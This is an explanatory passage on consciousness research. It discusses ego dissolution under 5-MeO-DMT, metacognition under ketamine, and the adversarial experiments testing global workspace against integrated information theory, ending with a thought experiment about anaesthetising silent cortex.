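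Ego dissolution is a more direct test. If a person on 5-MeO-DMT had a vivid experience with no representation of herself at all, then not every conscious state requires one. Defenders can reply that the theory requires only a minimal self-representation that marks the state as belonging to this person. Someone could lose her life story and the feeling of being a body and still keep that marker.

On these theories, the brain's representation of its own states is also usually unconscious, so people could not tell from their experience whether it was there. Reports of a vanished self therefore can't settle the matter. Experimenters would need some other sign of the representation, most obviously whether people can judge how reliable their perceptions are. Volunteers on low doses of ketamine became overconfident about their memories but could still rate their confidence, so they had not lost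 this ability. At the peak of a 5-MeO-DMT experience, most people could not give such ratings.

### Setting the theories against each other

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each side. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a series of these. Neither workspace theory nor integrated information theory won the first outright, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) reported the full results. The 256 participants looked at pictures while researchers recorded their brain activity. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchronised activity at the back of the cortex, which the researchers did not find. Workspace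 theory predicted a burst of activity when a picture disappeared, but this burst was mostly missing.

The participants were awake, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who have experiences while memory or planning fails. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe another experiment, in monkeys and mice, to test the two theories against each other. Their team includes Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal workspace theory.

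The closest drug study, *Opposing Network Patterns of Integration–Segregation in Psychedelic and Sedated States of Consciousness* (2026), compares how far brain networks work together or separately in people on psychedelics and in sedated people. It finds that the two kinds of drug shift this balance in opposite directions. The contrast helps describe the two states, but it doesn't favour either theory, because both tie consciousness to communication between brain areas.

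A drug could distinguish between the theories if it changed the brain's causal structure without changing what the brain broadcasts. Tononi and his colleagues hold that silent neurons contribute to experience if they are able to fire, but not if they are unable to. Suppose a surgeon anaesthetised a small patch of cortex that was already silent. The rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before, so on workspace theory the patient's experience should stay the same. On integrated information theory it should change, even though she might be unable to report the difference.
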